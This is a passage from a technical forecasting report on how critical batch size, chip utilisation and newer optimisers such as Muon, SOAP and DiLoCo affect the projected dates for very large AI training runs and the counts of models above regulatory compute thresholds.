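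### Batches above the critical size

The critical batch size is not a hard limit, so a developer at the latency wall could try to get past the wall with larger batches. This would help only a little. Under McCandlish and colleagues' trade-off formula, even an infinite batch would only halve the number of steps needed at the critical batch size. In that extreme case, the developer could train twice as many parameters on twice as much data in the same time, using four times the useful compute.

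Raw compute, meaning all the computation the chips perform, rises much faster than useful compute, meaning what a run with small batches would have needed to reach the same loss. The table shows an original calculation of both for a fixed critical batch size and depth, relative to a run at the critical batch size.

| Batch ÷ critical batch | Largest run, useful compute | Largest run, raw compute | Useful share of raw compute |
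|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1× | 50% |
| 2 | 1.8× | 2.7× | 33% |
| 3 | 2.3× | 4.5× | 25% |
| 9 | 3.2× | 16× | 10% |
| 99 | 3.9× | 196× | 1% |

Most of the possible gain comes from the first few doublings of batch size. Increasing the batch from 9 to 99 times the critical size adds about a fifth to useful compute but multiplies raw compute by 12. Raw compute has no upper limit at the wall, because a developer can always process more data per step, though with little benefit.

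If batch size and depth grow with the run, the maximum gain changes slightly, to 4.4 times for an α of 0.03 and 5.7 times for an α of 0.1. This gain is still small compared with the effect of the batch exponent, which moves the wall by several orders of magnitude.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP already includes this gain in one sense, because they count 20 tokens per parameter and ignore the extra data that a run at the critical batch size needs. If the critical batch size is 4 million tokens and 20 tokens per parameter is enough only with small batches, a run at that batch size needs 40 tokens per parameter. The limit then falls to 220 trillion parameters and 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP of useful compute. Larger batches could raise it back towards 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but not beyond.

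A shortage of new text could make the time limit tighter than any of these formulas suggest. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that models trained repeatedly on the same data reached the lowest loss with unusually small batches, probably because gradient noise helps prevent overfitting. The best batch for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 0.26 million tokens, about a third to a fifth of what two laws for training without repetition predict. Extrapolating from such experiments, Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could take over 20 years to approach its best result. Larger batches become preferable again under a deadline, but in some of Min's comparisons, a smaller batch on fewer chips still reached a lower loss in the same time than a larger batch on more chips.

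## How far does the correction move the projected dates?

A growth rate turns a run size into a date. If the largest training run grows by a constant factor each year, the time until it reaches a target is

years = ln(target ÷ start) ÷ ln(growth)

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 (July 2025, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) as the largest known training run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP is 20 times as large, so at fivefold annual growth it would come ln 20 ÷ ln 5 = 1.86 years later, in May 2027. Each further factor of ten takes 1.43 years at fivefold annual growth and 2.51 years at 2.5-fold annual growth.

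The dates below were calculated for this report and ignore batch-size limits. The last two columns start from a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026, the highest outside guess for Claude Mythos's training compute.

| Target (FLOP) | 5× a year from Grok 4 | 4× a year from Grok 4 | 2.5× a year from Grok 4 | 5× a year from mid-2026 run | 2.5× a year from mid-2026 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | May 2027 | September 2027 | October 2028 | October 2027 | September 2028 |
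| 10²⁹ | October 2028 | May 2029 | April 2031 | March 2029 | March 2031 |
| 10³⁰ | March 2030 | January 2031 | October 2033 | August 2030 | October 2033 |
| 10³¹ | September 2031 | August 2032 | April 2036 | January 2032 | April 2036 |

At fivefold growth, starting from Mythos instead of Grok 4 makes the dates later, because that trend would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, and the guess for Mythos is only 1.3 × 10²⁷. At 2.5-fold growth, the two starting points give almost the same dates. If the guess for Mythos is right, the largest runs grew about 2.6-fold in the year after Grok 4, but one guessed figure is weak evidence that the trend has changed. If no run had exceeded Grok 4's compute by December 2026, every date in the first three columns would be 17 months later.

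Batch-size limits can change these dates because large batches waste part of the compute, dividing the work finely lowers utilisation, and the latency wall eventually stops useful growth.

### Wasted compute delays capability, not raw compute

By the 2018 trade-off formula, a run needs 1 + batch ÷ critical batch times as much compute as it would with very small batches. Growth takes some time to supply the extra compute:

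delay = ln(1 + batch ÷ critical batch) ÷ ln(growth)

| Batch ÷ critical batch | Extra compute | Delay at 5× a year | Delay at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 1.13× | 1 month | 2 months |
| 0.54 (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.54× | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 2× | 5 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 4× | 10 months | 18 months |
| 9 | 10× | 17 months | 30 months |

This delay applies only to thresholds measured in useful compute. Wasted operations also count toward a threshold in raw compute, so a developer with a given cluster reaches that threshold on the same day whatever the batch size.

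The table measures the delay relative to a run that wastes no compute, but recent runs already waste some. Moving from DeepSeek-V3's ratio to the critical batch size would add only two months at fivefold annual growth. Algorithmic progress shortens the delay further in capability forecasts. If compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and makes up a lost factor of two in three months.

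The delay stays constant only if the batch grows as fast as the critical batch. Suppose instead that run length and step time stay the same, so the number of steps is fixed. Under the Chinchilla rule and Bergsma and colleagues' law, fivefold growth in useful compute raises the minimum number of steps by a factor of 1.54 a year. A run at half the critical batch size takes three times the minimum, so the minimum can triple before the fixed number of steps becomes too few. That takes 2.5 years, by which point the batch would have to be infinite. It would reach three times the critical size after 1.9 years. Larger batches can therefore replace faster steps for about two years, but they need more and more compute to reach the same loss.

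### Falling utilisation delays raw compute

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph don't convert the fall in utilisation beyond the cliff into a delay. The following illustration does so, using their estimate that utilisation falls as the 1/4 or 1/3 power of the number of chips. It makes three assumptions:

- All growth in computing capacity comes from adding chips, with the same chip speed and run length throughout.
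- Utilisation falls only once a cluster has more chips than the run can use efficiently.
- That efficient number grows as the square root of the run's compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's scaling rules give a power of 0.53.

Let *x* be the run's compute divided by 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where the cliff is, and *n* the number of chips relative to a run at the cliff. If utilisation falls as the power *p* of the excess in chips, then

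utilisation = (*n* ÷ √*x*)⁻ᵖ

The compute a cluster delivers is proportional to chips times utilisation, so *x* = *n* × utilisation. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = *x* × *x*^(*p* ÷ (2 − 2*p*))

The first factor is the number of chips the run would need without losses. The second is the multiplier that accounts for losses, which is *x*^(1/6) if *p* is 1/4 and *x*^(1/4) if *p* is 1/3. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP is 50 times the size of the cliff, so *x* is 50 and the run needs 50^(1/6) = 1.9 or 50^(1/4) = 2.7 times as many chips as it would at full utilisation. The delay is the time that growth takes to supply the extra chips.

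| Target (FLOP) | Extra chips | Remaining utilisation | Delay at 5× a year | Delay at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 1.3–1.5× | 67–76% | 2–3 months | 4–5 months |
| 10³⁰ | 1.9–2.7× | 38–52% | 5–7 months | 9–13 months |
| 10³¹ | 2.8–4.7× | 21–35% | 8–12 months | 14–20 months |

If capacity grows fivefold a year, the correction moves the projected date for 10³⁰ FLOP from March 2030 to between August and November 2030. Beyond the cliff, raw compute grows by a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 a year instead of 5.

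Some assumptions make the delay too short. The calculation assumes full utilisation up to the cliff, but by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's definition utilisation has already fallen by a fifth there. Including that loss adds almost two months to each delay at fivefold growth. Their powers also apply only while bandwidth is the bottleneck. Once latency becomes the bottleneck, utilisation halves whenever the number of chips doubles. On their figures, latency begins to cut utilisation at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a ninth of the wall, so the last row of the table probably understates the delay.

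Other assumptions make the estimated delay too long. Growth in the number of chips has accounted for only about 40 per cent of compute growth since 2018. If chips also became 1.41 times faster each year, and memory and networks improved at the same rate, the delay at 10³⁰ FLOP would shrink to three or four months.

The batch size matters more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule gives a batch of about 51 million tokens at 10³⁰ FLOP, while Bergsma and colleagues' law puts the critical size at 1.1 billion tokens. The number of chips a run can use efficiently is proportional to the batch size, so a batch seven times larger would restore full utilisation. That larger batch would be a third of the critical size, and the extra waste would delay useful compute by about two months. If the measured law holds at this scale, a developer would choose the larger batch over losing half the cluster's output.

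The illustration also assumes that developers can keep multiplying their chips. At the H100 speed used earlier, a three-month run of 10³⁰ FLOP would need about 320 million chips without losses and 610 to 840 million with losses. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

### When growth would reach the latency wall

The latency wall limits only useful compute. The next table gives the projected date for each position of the wall derived in the previous section, for three-month runs and compute growth starting from Grok 4. The batch is 4 million tokens for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, unless the first column gives another figure.

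| Batch size | Latency wall (FLOP) | Date at 5× a year | Date at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 million tokens | 5 × 10²⁹ | late 2029 | early 2033 |
| Fixed at 17 million tokens | 5 × 10³⁰ | early 2031 | mid-2035 |
| Batch exponent 0.135 | 2 × 10³¹ | early 2032 | early 2037 |
| Batch exponent 1/6 | 8 × 10³¹ | end of 2032 | mid-2038 |
| Batch exponent 0.235 | 2 × 10³³ | end of 2034 | early 2042 |
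| Batch exponent 0.23, from 34 million tokens | 3 × 10³⁵ | early 2038 | mid-2047 |
| Batch exponent 0.335 | 4 × 10³⁶ | late 2039 | 2050 |

Published batch sizes already make the first two rows unlikely, which leaves projected dates from 2032 to 2039 at fivefold growth. Within that range, changing the exponent from 1/6, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, to 0.235, which is close to the direct measurements, moves the date by two years.

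These dates are when an extrapolated trend crosses the wall, and they don't imply that anyone will have the billions of chips needed to train such models by then. They also leave out the fall in utilisation before the wall, which would add 9 to 13 months by 2 × 10³¹ FLOP under the assumptions above, and more once latency becomes the main constraint.

In late 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that the latency barrier was at about 10³¹ FLOP and "about seven years away". They assumed that training compute would grow 4.2 times a year and put the largest run at the time two orders of magnitude below 10²⁸ FLOP, or at 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute growing at that rate would take eight years to reach 10³¹ FLOP, so late 2032 fits their assumptions better than late 2031.

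### The growth rate matters more

For a run of 10³⁰ FLOP, batch-size limits affect the projected date much less than uncertainty about compute growth does. Each row in this original calculation changes only one assumption in the fivefold baseline.

| Change in assumption | Delay at 10³⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Utilisation falls beyond 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP (batch exponent 0.235) | 1–2 months |
| Training at the critical batch size (useful compute only) | 5 months |
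| Utilisation falls beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5–7 months |
| Start from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026 | 5 months |
| Growth of 4× a year | 9 months |
| Runs stop lengthening in May 2027 and nothing replaces the lost growth | 9 months |
| Starting run ten times smaller | 17 months |
| Growth of 2.5× a year | 43 months |

Waste and falling utilisation reinforce each other. A run at the critical batch size wastes half its compute, so it must perform 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP to get 10³⁰ FLOP of useful compute, and utilisation is lower at that larger size. Together, the two corrections delay the projected dates by 11 to 14 months. This is the most they add under the assumptions above, and it is less than a third of the effect of halving the growth rate.

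Epoch AI expects training runs to stop lengthening around 2027. If they do, compute growth will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster, and adding chips faster would make the batch-size limit matter sooner. The utilisation correction therefore matters more for a forecast that keeps fivefold growth after 2027 than for one in which growth slows.

Slower growth also delays the point at which forecasts need correcting. At fivefold growth, the trend reaches 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where utilisation drops sharply, in October 2027. At 2.5-fold growth it gets there in July 2029, so forecasts for earlier dates need no correction for utilisation. Corrections after that date are longer than at fivefold growth, because slower growth takes more time to make up the same loss.

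### Legal thresholds and model counts

Batch-size limits do not affect whether a developer can reach the legal thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ in 2023. The first model above 10²⁶ in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok 3, in February 2025. If latency were the only limit, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could finish in about four hours, based on the previous section's formula for minimum run time and a batch exponent of 1/6.

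The distinction between raw and useful compute still affects which models the thresholds cover. Training at the critical batch size takes twice the compute of training with small batches, so a model that would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP reaches 10²⁶. Two equally capable models can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold because one developer used larger batches to finish sooner. For runs up to the critical batch size, the difference is at most a factor of two, which is within the error of most outside estimates of training compute.

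Regulators also need to know how many models will qualify. Epoch AI projected this number for notable models, meaning those with state-of-the-art results, many citations or other historical importance. It counted each large training run once, leaving out later variants built on the same run. It estimated the size of the largest run from investment in the largest cluster, chip performance per dollar and run length, then used the historical distribution to estimate how far below that run the other models would fall.

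| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by start of 2027 | By start of 2030 | Largest cluster in 2030 | First model above 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion | 2029 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion | 2028 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion | 2027 |

In the median scenario, training compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. None of the scenarios includes a batch-size limit, and adding one would hardly change the counts. The projection is in raw compute, so waste doesn't affect it. Utilisation falls only in runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 200 times the California threshold, so only the largest models would be smaller than projected. In the median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run.

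Epoch AI's sensitivity test supports the same conclusion. The projected number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP depended more on the total number of models and on how compute is distributed among them than on investment, even though investment in 2030 varied by a factor of about 300. Hardware efficiency and run length had little effect. The projection already allows for utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent, a threefold range that is wider than the loss calculated above for a run of 10³⁰ FLOP.

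The projected counts may also be too high for reasons unrelated to batch size. A list that Epoch AI compiled around mid-2025 has 33 models of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but only two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The median projection was about ten models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2026. Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP also suggests that developers are crossing the threshold more slowly than Epoch AI projected. Secrecy makes a proper count impossible, since several models on the list, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

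### Checking the 2024 forecast

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also made a forecast that developers will soon be able to test. They expected utilisation to start falling at about 10²⁸ FLOP, which training compute growing 4.2 times a year would reach in three years, in late 2027.

The largest training runs are roughly on schedule, as far as outsiders can tell. If run sizes grow by a factor of 4.2 a year from 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2024, they reach 10²⁷ by mid-2026. Outside guesses of Claude Mythos's training compute would put the largest runs between six months behind that forecast and two months ahead of it. To reach 10²⁸ by November 2027, run sizes would have to grow by a factor of about 4.4 a year from the highest guess, or nearly 9 a year from the lowest.

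The hardware for such a run is nearly in place. At the H100 speed used earlier, all of Colossus 2 could perform 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, or about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, could have performed slightly more than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's dashboard projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months of 16-bit arithmetic. A single-site run of 10²⁸ FLOP is therefore possible around the forecast date, but only if a developer gives most of its largest site to one model or trains for longer than three months.

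Evidence on utilisation comes from much smaller clusters. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia method for deciding how to split each layer's weights and data among chips, and when to fetch weights that a chip doesn't store. With this method, a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters ran at 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second on 12,288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Speed per chip was only 2 per cent lower than on 4,096 chips.

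At that speed, the cluster would take three months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time would need about 2.4 million of these chips, nearly 200 times as many as in the test. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model also implies high utilisation on a cluster of 12,288 chips, so the result is compatible with their forecast but can't confirm it.

The test also avoided the batch-size limit. The 2 per cent figure is for weak scaling, in which work grows in proportion to the number of chips. For a fixed model, that means a larger batch. Fan and colleagues calculate that the time available to hide the fetching of an expert's weights depends on how many tokens the expert processes, not on how large its weights are. If developers kept adding chips after the batch had stopped growing, each chip would have fewer tokens to process and spend more time waiting. The forecast concerns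 that situation, which a test with constant tokens per chip doesn't reproduce.

Better software could postpone the fall in utilisation or make up for part of it. On 256 to 1,024 chips, Fan and colleagues' method was 27 to 31 per cent faster than a tuned combination of older methods that included pipeline parallelism. If compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of that size equals about two months of growth. It would offset the whole delay calculated above for 10²⁹ FLOP at the lower of the two powers, and less than half of the delay for 10³⁰.

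On the trend from Grok 4, runs reach 10²⁸ FLOP in May 2027 at fivefold growth and in October 2028 at 2.5-fold growth. High utilisation at that size would not necessarily refute Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, because their figure of 10²⁸ assumes H100 servers with ordinary connections between them. They thought that specialised high-bandwidth connections already on sale in 2024 would raise it to about 10³⁰. Utilisation would then start to fall in 2030 at fivefold growth and in 2033 at 2.5-fold growth.

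## What does the correction assume about optimisers?

The published forecasts assume that optimisers will keep working roughly as they do now. In the latency-wall calculations by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph and by Epoch AI, each optimiser step consists of one forward and one backward pass, and every copy of the model must receive the same update before the next step begins. The batch size follows either a simple growth rule or a fitted law, and the fitted laws are based mostly on data from Adam or AdamW. Both are first-order optimisers, which use the gradient but not the curvature (how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change).

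A new optimiser could therefore change the forecast by making larger batches useful, which raises the wall, or by adding serial work to each step, which lowers it.

### Why curvature matters more for large batches

A model with two parameters shows why it helps to use curvature. Suppose the loss is shaped like a long, narrow valley, with a curvature of 100 across it and 1 along it. Plain gradient descent multiplies the error in each direction by 1 − learning rate × curvature each step. With a learning rate above 0.02, the model overshoots further each time across the valley and training diverges. At 0.01, the error across the valley disappears in one step, but the error along it shrinks by only 1 per cent per step and takes 458 steps to fall to a hundredth. Momentum would reduce this to a few dozen steps. Larger batches wouldn't help, because the gradients in this example are already exact.

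Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature. It can then use a learning rate of 1 and reach the bottom of the valley in one step.

This advantage disappears when the gradients are noisy. Suppose the starting error along the valley is 1 and single-example gradients in that direction have a variance of 100. With a batch of 100 examples, one full Newton step replaces the starting error with a random error that is typically just as large. With a million examples, the random error is about 0.01. A developer with small batches would have to lower the learning rate to average out the noise over many steps, and at a rate of 0.01 Newton's method moves along the valley as slowly as gradient descent. Using curvature therefore mainly reduces the minimum number of steps, which raises the critical batch size.

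Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, prove a more general version. For any large enough data budget, they construct a two-parameter problem in which gradient descent beats Newton's method when each batch is one example but loses to it when a single batch uses the whole budget, even if both methods use the best possible learning rate and momentum.

### Adam, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

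Newton's method is impractical for language models because it requires a curvature for every pair of parameters. Practical optimisers estimate some of this information from the gradients. In the next table, G is the gradient for one weight matrix, written as a matrix of the same shape. The optimiser multiplies the update by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

| Optimiser | Running averages it keeps | Update |
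|---|---|---|
| Adam | M, of G; V, of the squares of G's entries | M ÷ √V, separately for each parameter |
| Shampoo | L, of GGᵀ; R, of GᵀG | L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) |
| SOAP | L and R, plus Adam's two averages | Rotate G to the main directions of L and R, apply Adam, rotate back |
| Muon | M, of G | UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ |

Adam can correct for a valley in the loss that lines up with individual parameters, but not for one that runs diagonally between them. Shampoo also keeps averages of how the gradient's rows vary together and how its columns vary together, so it can rescale combinations of parameters. SOAP uses these averages to find better axes and then runs Adam along them.

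Muon splits its averaged gradient into independent directions, whose strengths are the entries of Σ, and makes all the strengths roughly equal, so a direction with a strength of 1 contributes about as much to the update as one with a strength of 100. Without its running averages, Shampoo would give the same update as Muon without momentum. Muon needs less memory than Adam, but it works only on matrices, so developers usually keep AdamW for the remaining parameters.

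Muon avoids an exact decomposition by repeating a short series of matrix multiplications. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used five repetitions, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) used 16. Each repetition takes three multiplications in sequence, so Muon adds 15 to 48 serial multiplications per step. Different layers can do these at the same time, so the number doesn't grow with depth. At 9 microseconds per multiplication, this would lengthen the 3.6-millisecond minimum step by 4 to 12 per cent and lower the latency wall by 7 to 20 per cent (an original calculation). The reduction in the latency wall is small compared with the effect of a larger batch.

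### How much larger can batches be?

Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compared Muon with AdamW on models of 100 million to 4 billion parameters. The company tested 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 500-million-parameter models trained on web text and Python code. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW in less time with the same number of chips, or in the same time with fewer chips.

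The comparison also measured the ratio of tokens AdamW needed to tokens Muon needed. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this ratio stayed above one and didn't fall as the batch grew. By the 2018 trade-off formula, it approximates the ratio of the optimisers' minimum data at small batches and of their minimum steps at very large ones. Muon therefore has a larger critical batch size than AdamW if the ratio rises with batch size, but not if it stays constant, because Muon then saves the same proportion of data and steps. The ratio generally rose at high target losses, but at lower ones, which matter more for long runs, the evidence shows only that it didn't fall.

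Abreu, Kakade and colleagues found a clearer difference in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025). They trained models of 150 million parameters to a fixed loss at batch sizes of 1.2 million tokens or more. Increasing the batch size beyond about 4 million tokens barely reduced the number of steps AdamW needed, while SOAP and Muon continued to need fewer steps up to about 12 million. This suggests that the largest useful batch is about three times larger for SOAP and Muon, although the team tuned fewer settings at this model size than in their smaller experiments.

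Gauss-Newton is an idealised optimiser that uses much fuller curvature information than SOAP or Muon. With extremely large batches, it reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, while SOAP took 292 and Muon about 860. A version of Gauss-Newton that ignored interactions between layers took 78 steps, so most of the benefit doesn't require tracking curvature across the whole model.

However, the 54 steps don't measure training time. Abreu and colleagues calculated each Gauss-Newton step by running Muon on a simplified copy of the problem, with about 131,000 tokens at a time, so a batch of 240 million tokens takes about 1,800 serial updates. The whole run therefore contains nearly 100,000 serial updates, far more than SOAP's 292. The researchers present the method as a way to study the limits of optimisation rather than as a practical optimiser. It would help with the latency wall only if someone found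 a much more parallel way to calculate the step.

In the largest comparison, Khona and colleagues at Nvidia trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 3 trillion tokens. They used AdamW with batches of 25 million tokens and Muon with batches of 25, 50 and 75 million. The model trained with Muon at 75 million scored 74.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 73.4 for the one trained with AdamW at 25 million. It also scored higher on mathematics and commonsense reasoning, but slightly lower on coding.

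Bergsma and colleagues' law gives a critical batch of 56 million tokens for AdamW in a run with that much data. Tripling the batch from 25 to 75 million tokens should then require 62 per cent more data to reach the same loss. The Muon runs used no extra data, and their results suggest that Muon either has a larger critical batch or learns enough more from each token to make up for the data wasted by the larger batch. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. Also, only the larger-batch runs started with small batches and increased them, which probably helped.

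In other experiments, Khona and colleagues trained with Muon and a modified version of SOAP at batches of up to 100 million tokens. Standard SOAP updates its axes only every ten steps or so, and without the latest gradient. With large batches, this caused spikes in the loss, and an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. They fixed the problem by updating the axes at every step with the current gradient, which added computation to each step.

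### Tuning can hide the real limit

Shallue and colleagues' warning about badly tuned learning rates also applies to other settings, because a run with 16 times the batch size takes a sixteenth as many steps to process the same data.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the optimiser shrinks the weights by 0.01 per cent per step, so the effect of early updates fades over about 10,000 steps. A run of 100,000 steps is ten times as long as that, but if it is cut to 6,250 steps, it ends before the early updates have faded. Weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with an average over recent steps, is also affected. A window of 1,000 steps covers 1 per cent of the longer run but 16 per cent of the shorter one, so the shorter run's average includes weights from relatively earlier in training, which are much worse.

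Momentum is harder to adjust. A coefficient of 0.95 averages gradients over roughly the last 20 steps. At 16 times the batch size, it would have to fall to 0.44 to average over the same number of tokens. Yet Dang and colleagues found that leaving momentum unchanged usually worked better, perhaps because momentum makes higher learning rates stable. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) derives a theoretical lower bound on Muon's critical batch size. Nesterov momentum, a variant of standard momentum, raises this bound substantially, and weight decay raises it modestly.

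No simple rule replaces retuning when the batch size changes. Dang and colleagues tested 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings in language modelling and 648 in image classification. The best overall rule for language kept the learning rates fixed and increased weight decay in proportion to the batch size. For images, the best rule scaled the learning rates with the square root of the batch size and left weight decay unchanged. Two rules derived from theory did worse on language than changing nothing once the batch reached 1 million tokens. Li and colleagues likewise found that the ratio of learning rate to batch size does not determine the result. Lowering the learning rate gave a lower final loss than raising the batch size, even when the two approaches had matching ratios throughout training and used the same data.

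The narrow-valley example helps explain why the rules fail. Dang and colleagues took a partly trained model, raised its batch from 128,000 to 2 million tokens and scaled the learning rate by the square root, and the loss became worse than with the small batch. Keeping small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions removed 35 to 59.5 per cent of the difference in loss for most of training, while doing the same in 768 random directions removed almost none. A single learning-rate rule was evidently wrong for a few steep directions. Merrill and colleagues also used square-root scaling in the experiments where they measured a plateau near 17 million tokens, so the plateau could be partly a result of tuning.

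The best optimiser depends on the batch size, even when each optimiser is fully retuned. Dang and colleagues trained small models on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimisers, tuning each one separately at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it came third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. A comparison at one batch size is therefore poor evidence about which optimiser is best at much larger ones.

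With good tuning, the loss can change very little as batch size grows. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model with 208 million parameters on 10.4 billion tokens, retuning the learning rate at each batch size. It used a version of Muon that rescales every weight matrix to a fixed size after each step, so weight decay has almost no effect and doesn't need tuning. The best loss varied by only 0.001 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by at most 0.004 with 2 million included.

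Bergsma and colleagues' law gives an AdamW critical batch of about 4.1 million tokens for this run. Combined with the trade-off formula and Epoch AI's loss formula, it predicts that the loss would rise by about 0.06 as the batch grew from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The measured rise was much smaller. This optimiser could have a higher critical batch, but the trade-off formula is also known to overstate the advantage of small batches, which may explain the gap. The sweep ended before it reached the limit, so it shows only that the critical batch is above 2 million tokens.

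### Synchronising less often

Some training methods drop the assumption that all copies of the model synchronise at every step. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind designed for training across data centres with slow connections between them. It works as follows:

1. Each of several copies starts with the same weights and receives its own share of the data.
2. Each copy takes a number of ordinary optimiser steps, often 30, without contacting the others.
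3. The copies calculate how far their weights have moved and average these changes.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser with momentum uses the average to update the shared weights, and every copy starts again from them.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism at 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the resulting trends to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

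| Copies | Loss against data parallelism, 35 million parameters | 2.4 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.2% |
| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | – |

Splitting the work hurt larger models less, although the improvement for four copies seems to have stopped after 2.4 billion parameters. Under the fitted relation between loss and model size, even a 1.1 per cent higher loss is equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the compute.

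Synchronising copies less often does not, on its own, reduce the number of serial steps. A run on 200 billion tokens with a total batch of 4 million takes 50,000 steps. If the copies synchronise every 30 steps, they exchange weights only about 1,700 times, but each copy still has to take all 50,000 steps in order. Each step still passes through all the layers and requires communication between the chips that share a copy. DiLoCo can shorten steps that were delayed by slow connections between copies, but only a larger total batch reduces the number of steps.

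DiLoCo seems to make larger batches useful. The optimal batch grew with model size raised to the power 0.28 in data-parallel training, while with DiLoCo the exponent was between 0.44 and 0.51. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo's fitted optimal batch was two to five times that of data parallelism. The optimal batch was also larger when DiLoCo used a single copy of the model, which has no other copies to communicate with, so the outer optimiser accounts for at least part of the gain.

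Muon increases the gain further. MuLoCo is DiLoCo with Muon instead of AdamW for the ordinary steps. At 3.1 billion parameters, its critical batch, which Thérien and colleagues define as the largest batch whose loss is within 1 per cent of the best, was two to four times DiLoCo's. They also used MuLoCo with a single copy to train a 15-billion-parameter model on 305 billion tokens, in batches of 16 million tokens. It matched the best of the other methods, whose batches were 4 to 16 times smaller. By the law for AdamW, the critical batch for that much data is about 19 million tokens, so a batch of 16 million would normally need about 80 per cent more data than a very small one.

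### A larger batch or faster growth?

A better optimiser could multiply the critical batch by the same factor at every run size or raise the batch exponent. Doubling the critical batch multiplies the latency wall by four, which is equivalent to 10 months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year. The effect is somewhat larger if the critical batch grows faster than the model's depth.

The next table, calculated for this report, shows how much later fivefold annual growth would reach the wall under each change. The first column of results starts from a wall of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP and the second from 2 × 10³³. Changes to the exponent apply to runs above the reference size of 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

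| Change | Delay from a batch exponent of 0.135 | Delay from 0.235 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 2 times larger | 10 months | 13 months |
| Batch 3 times larger | 16 months | 20 months |
| Batch 4 times larger | 21 months | 26 months |
| Batch exponent 0.05 higher | 15 months | 24 months |
| Batch exponent 0.10 higher | 34 months | 56 months |

Most of the evidence supports only a constant factor. Abreu and colleagues' threefold gain and Khona and colleagues' comparison at 75 million tokens each come from one model size and one amount of data. Essential AI tested models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, and reported that AdamW needed about 2 billion extra tokens to reach a loss of 3.2 at every size. That result covers only one target loss, so it can't show how the gap changes in longer runs that reach lower losses.

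DiLoCo is the exception. Charles and colleagues' fits, converted to powers of compute, give exponents of 0.14 for data parallelism and 0.22 to 0.26 for DiLoCo. If the critical batch exponent rose from 0.235 by the smallest of these differences, about 0.08, the wall would move by more than three years. But the fits describe the optimal batch rather than the critical batch. Their exponent for data parallelism is also lower than the 0.19 to 0.33 in other studies, while DiLoCo's exponents fall within that range, so part of the apparent improvement may come from an unusually low baseline.

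### Will better optimisers remove the limit?

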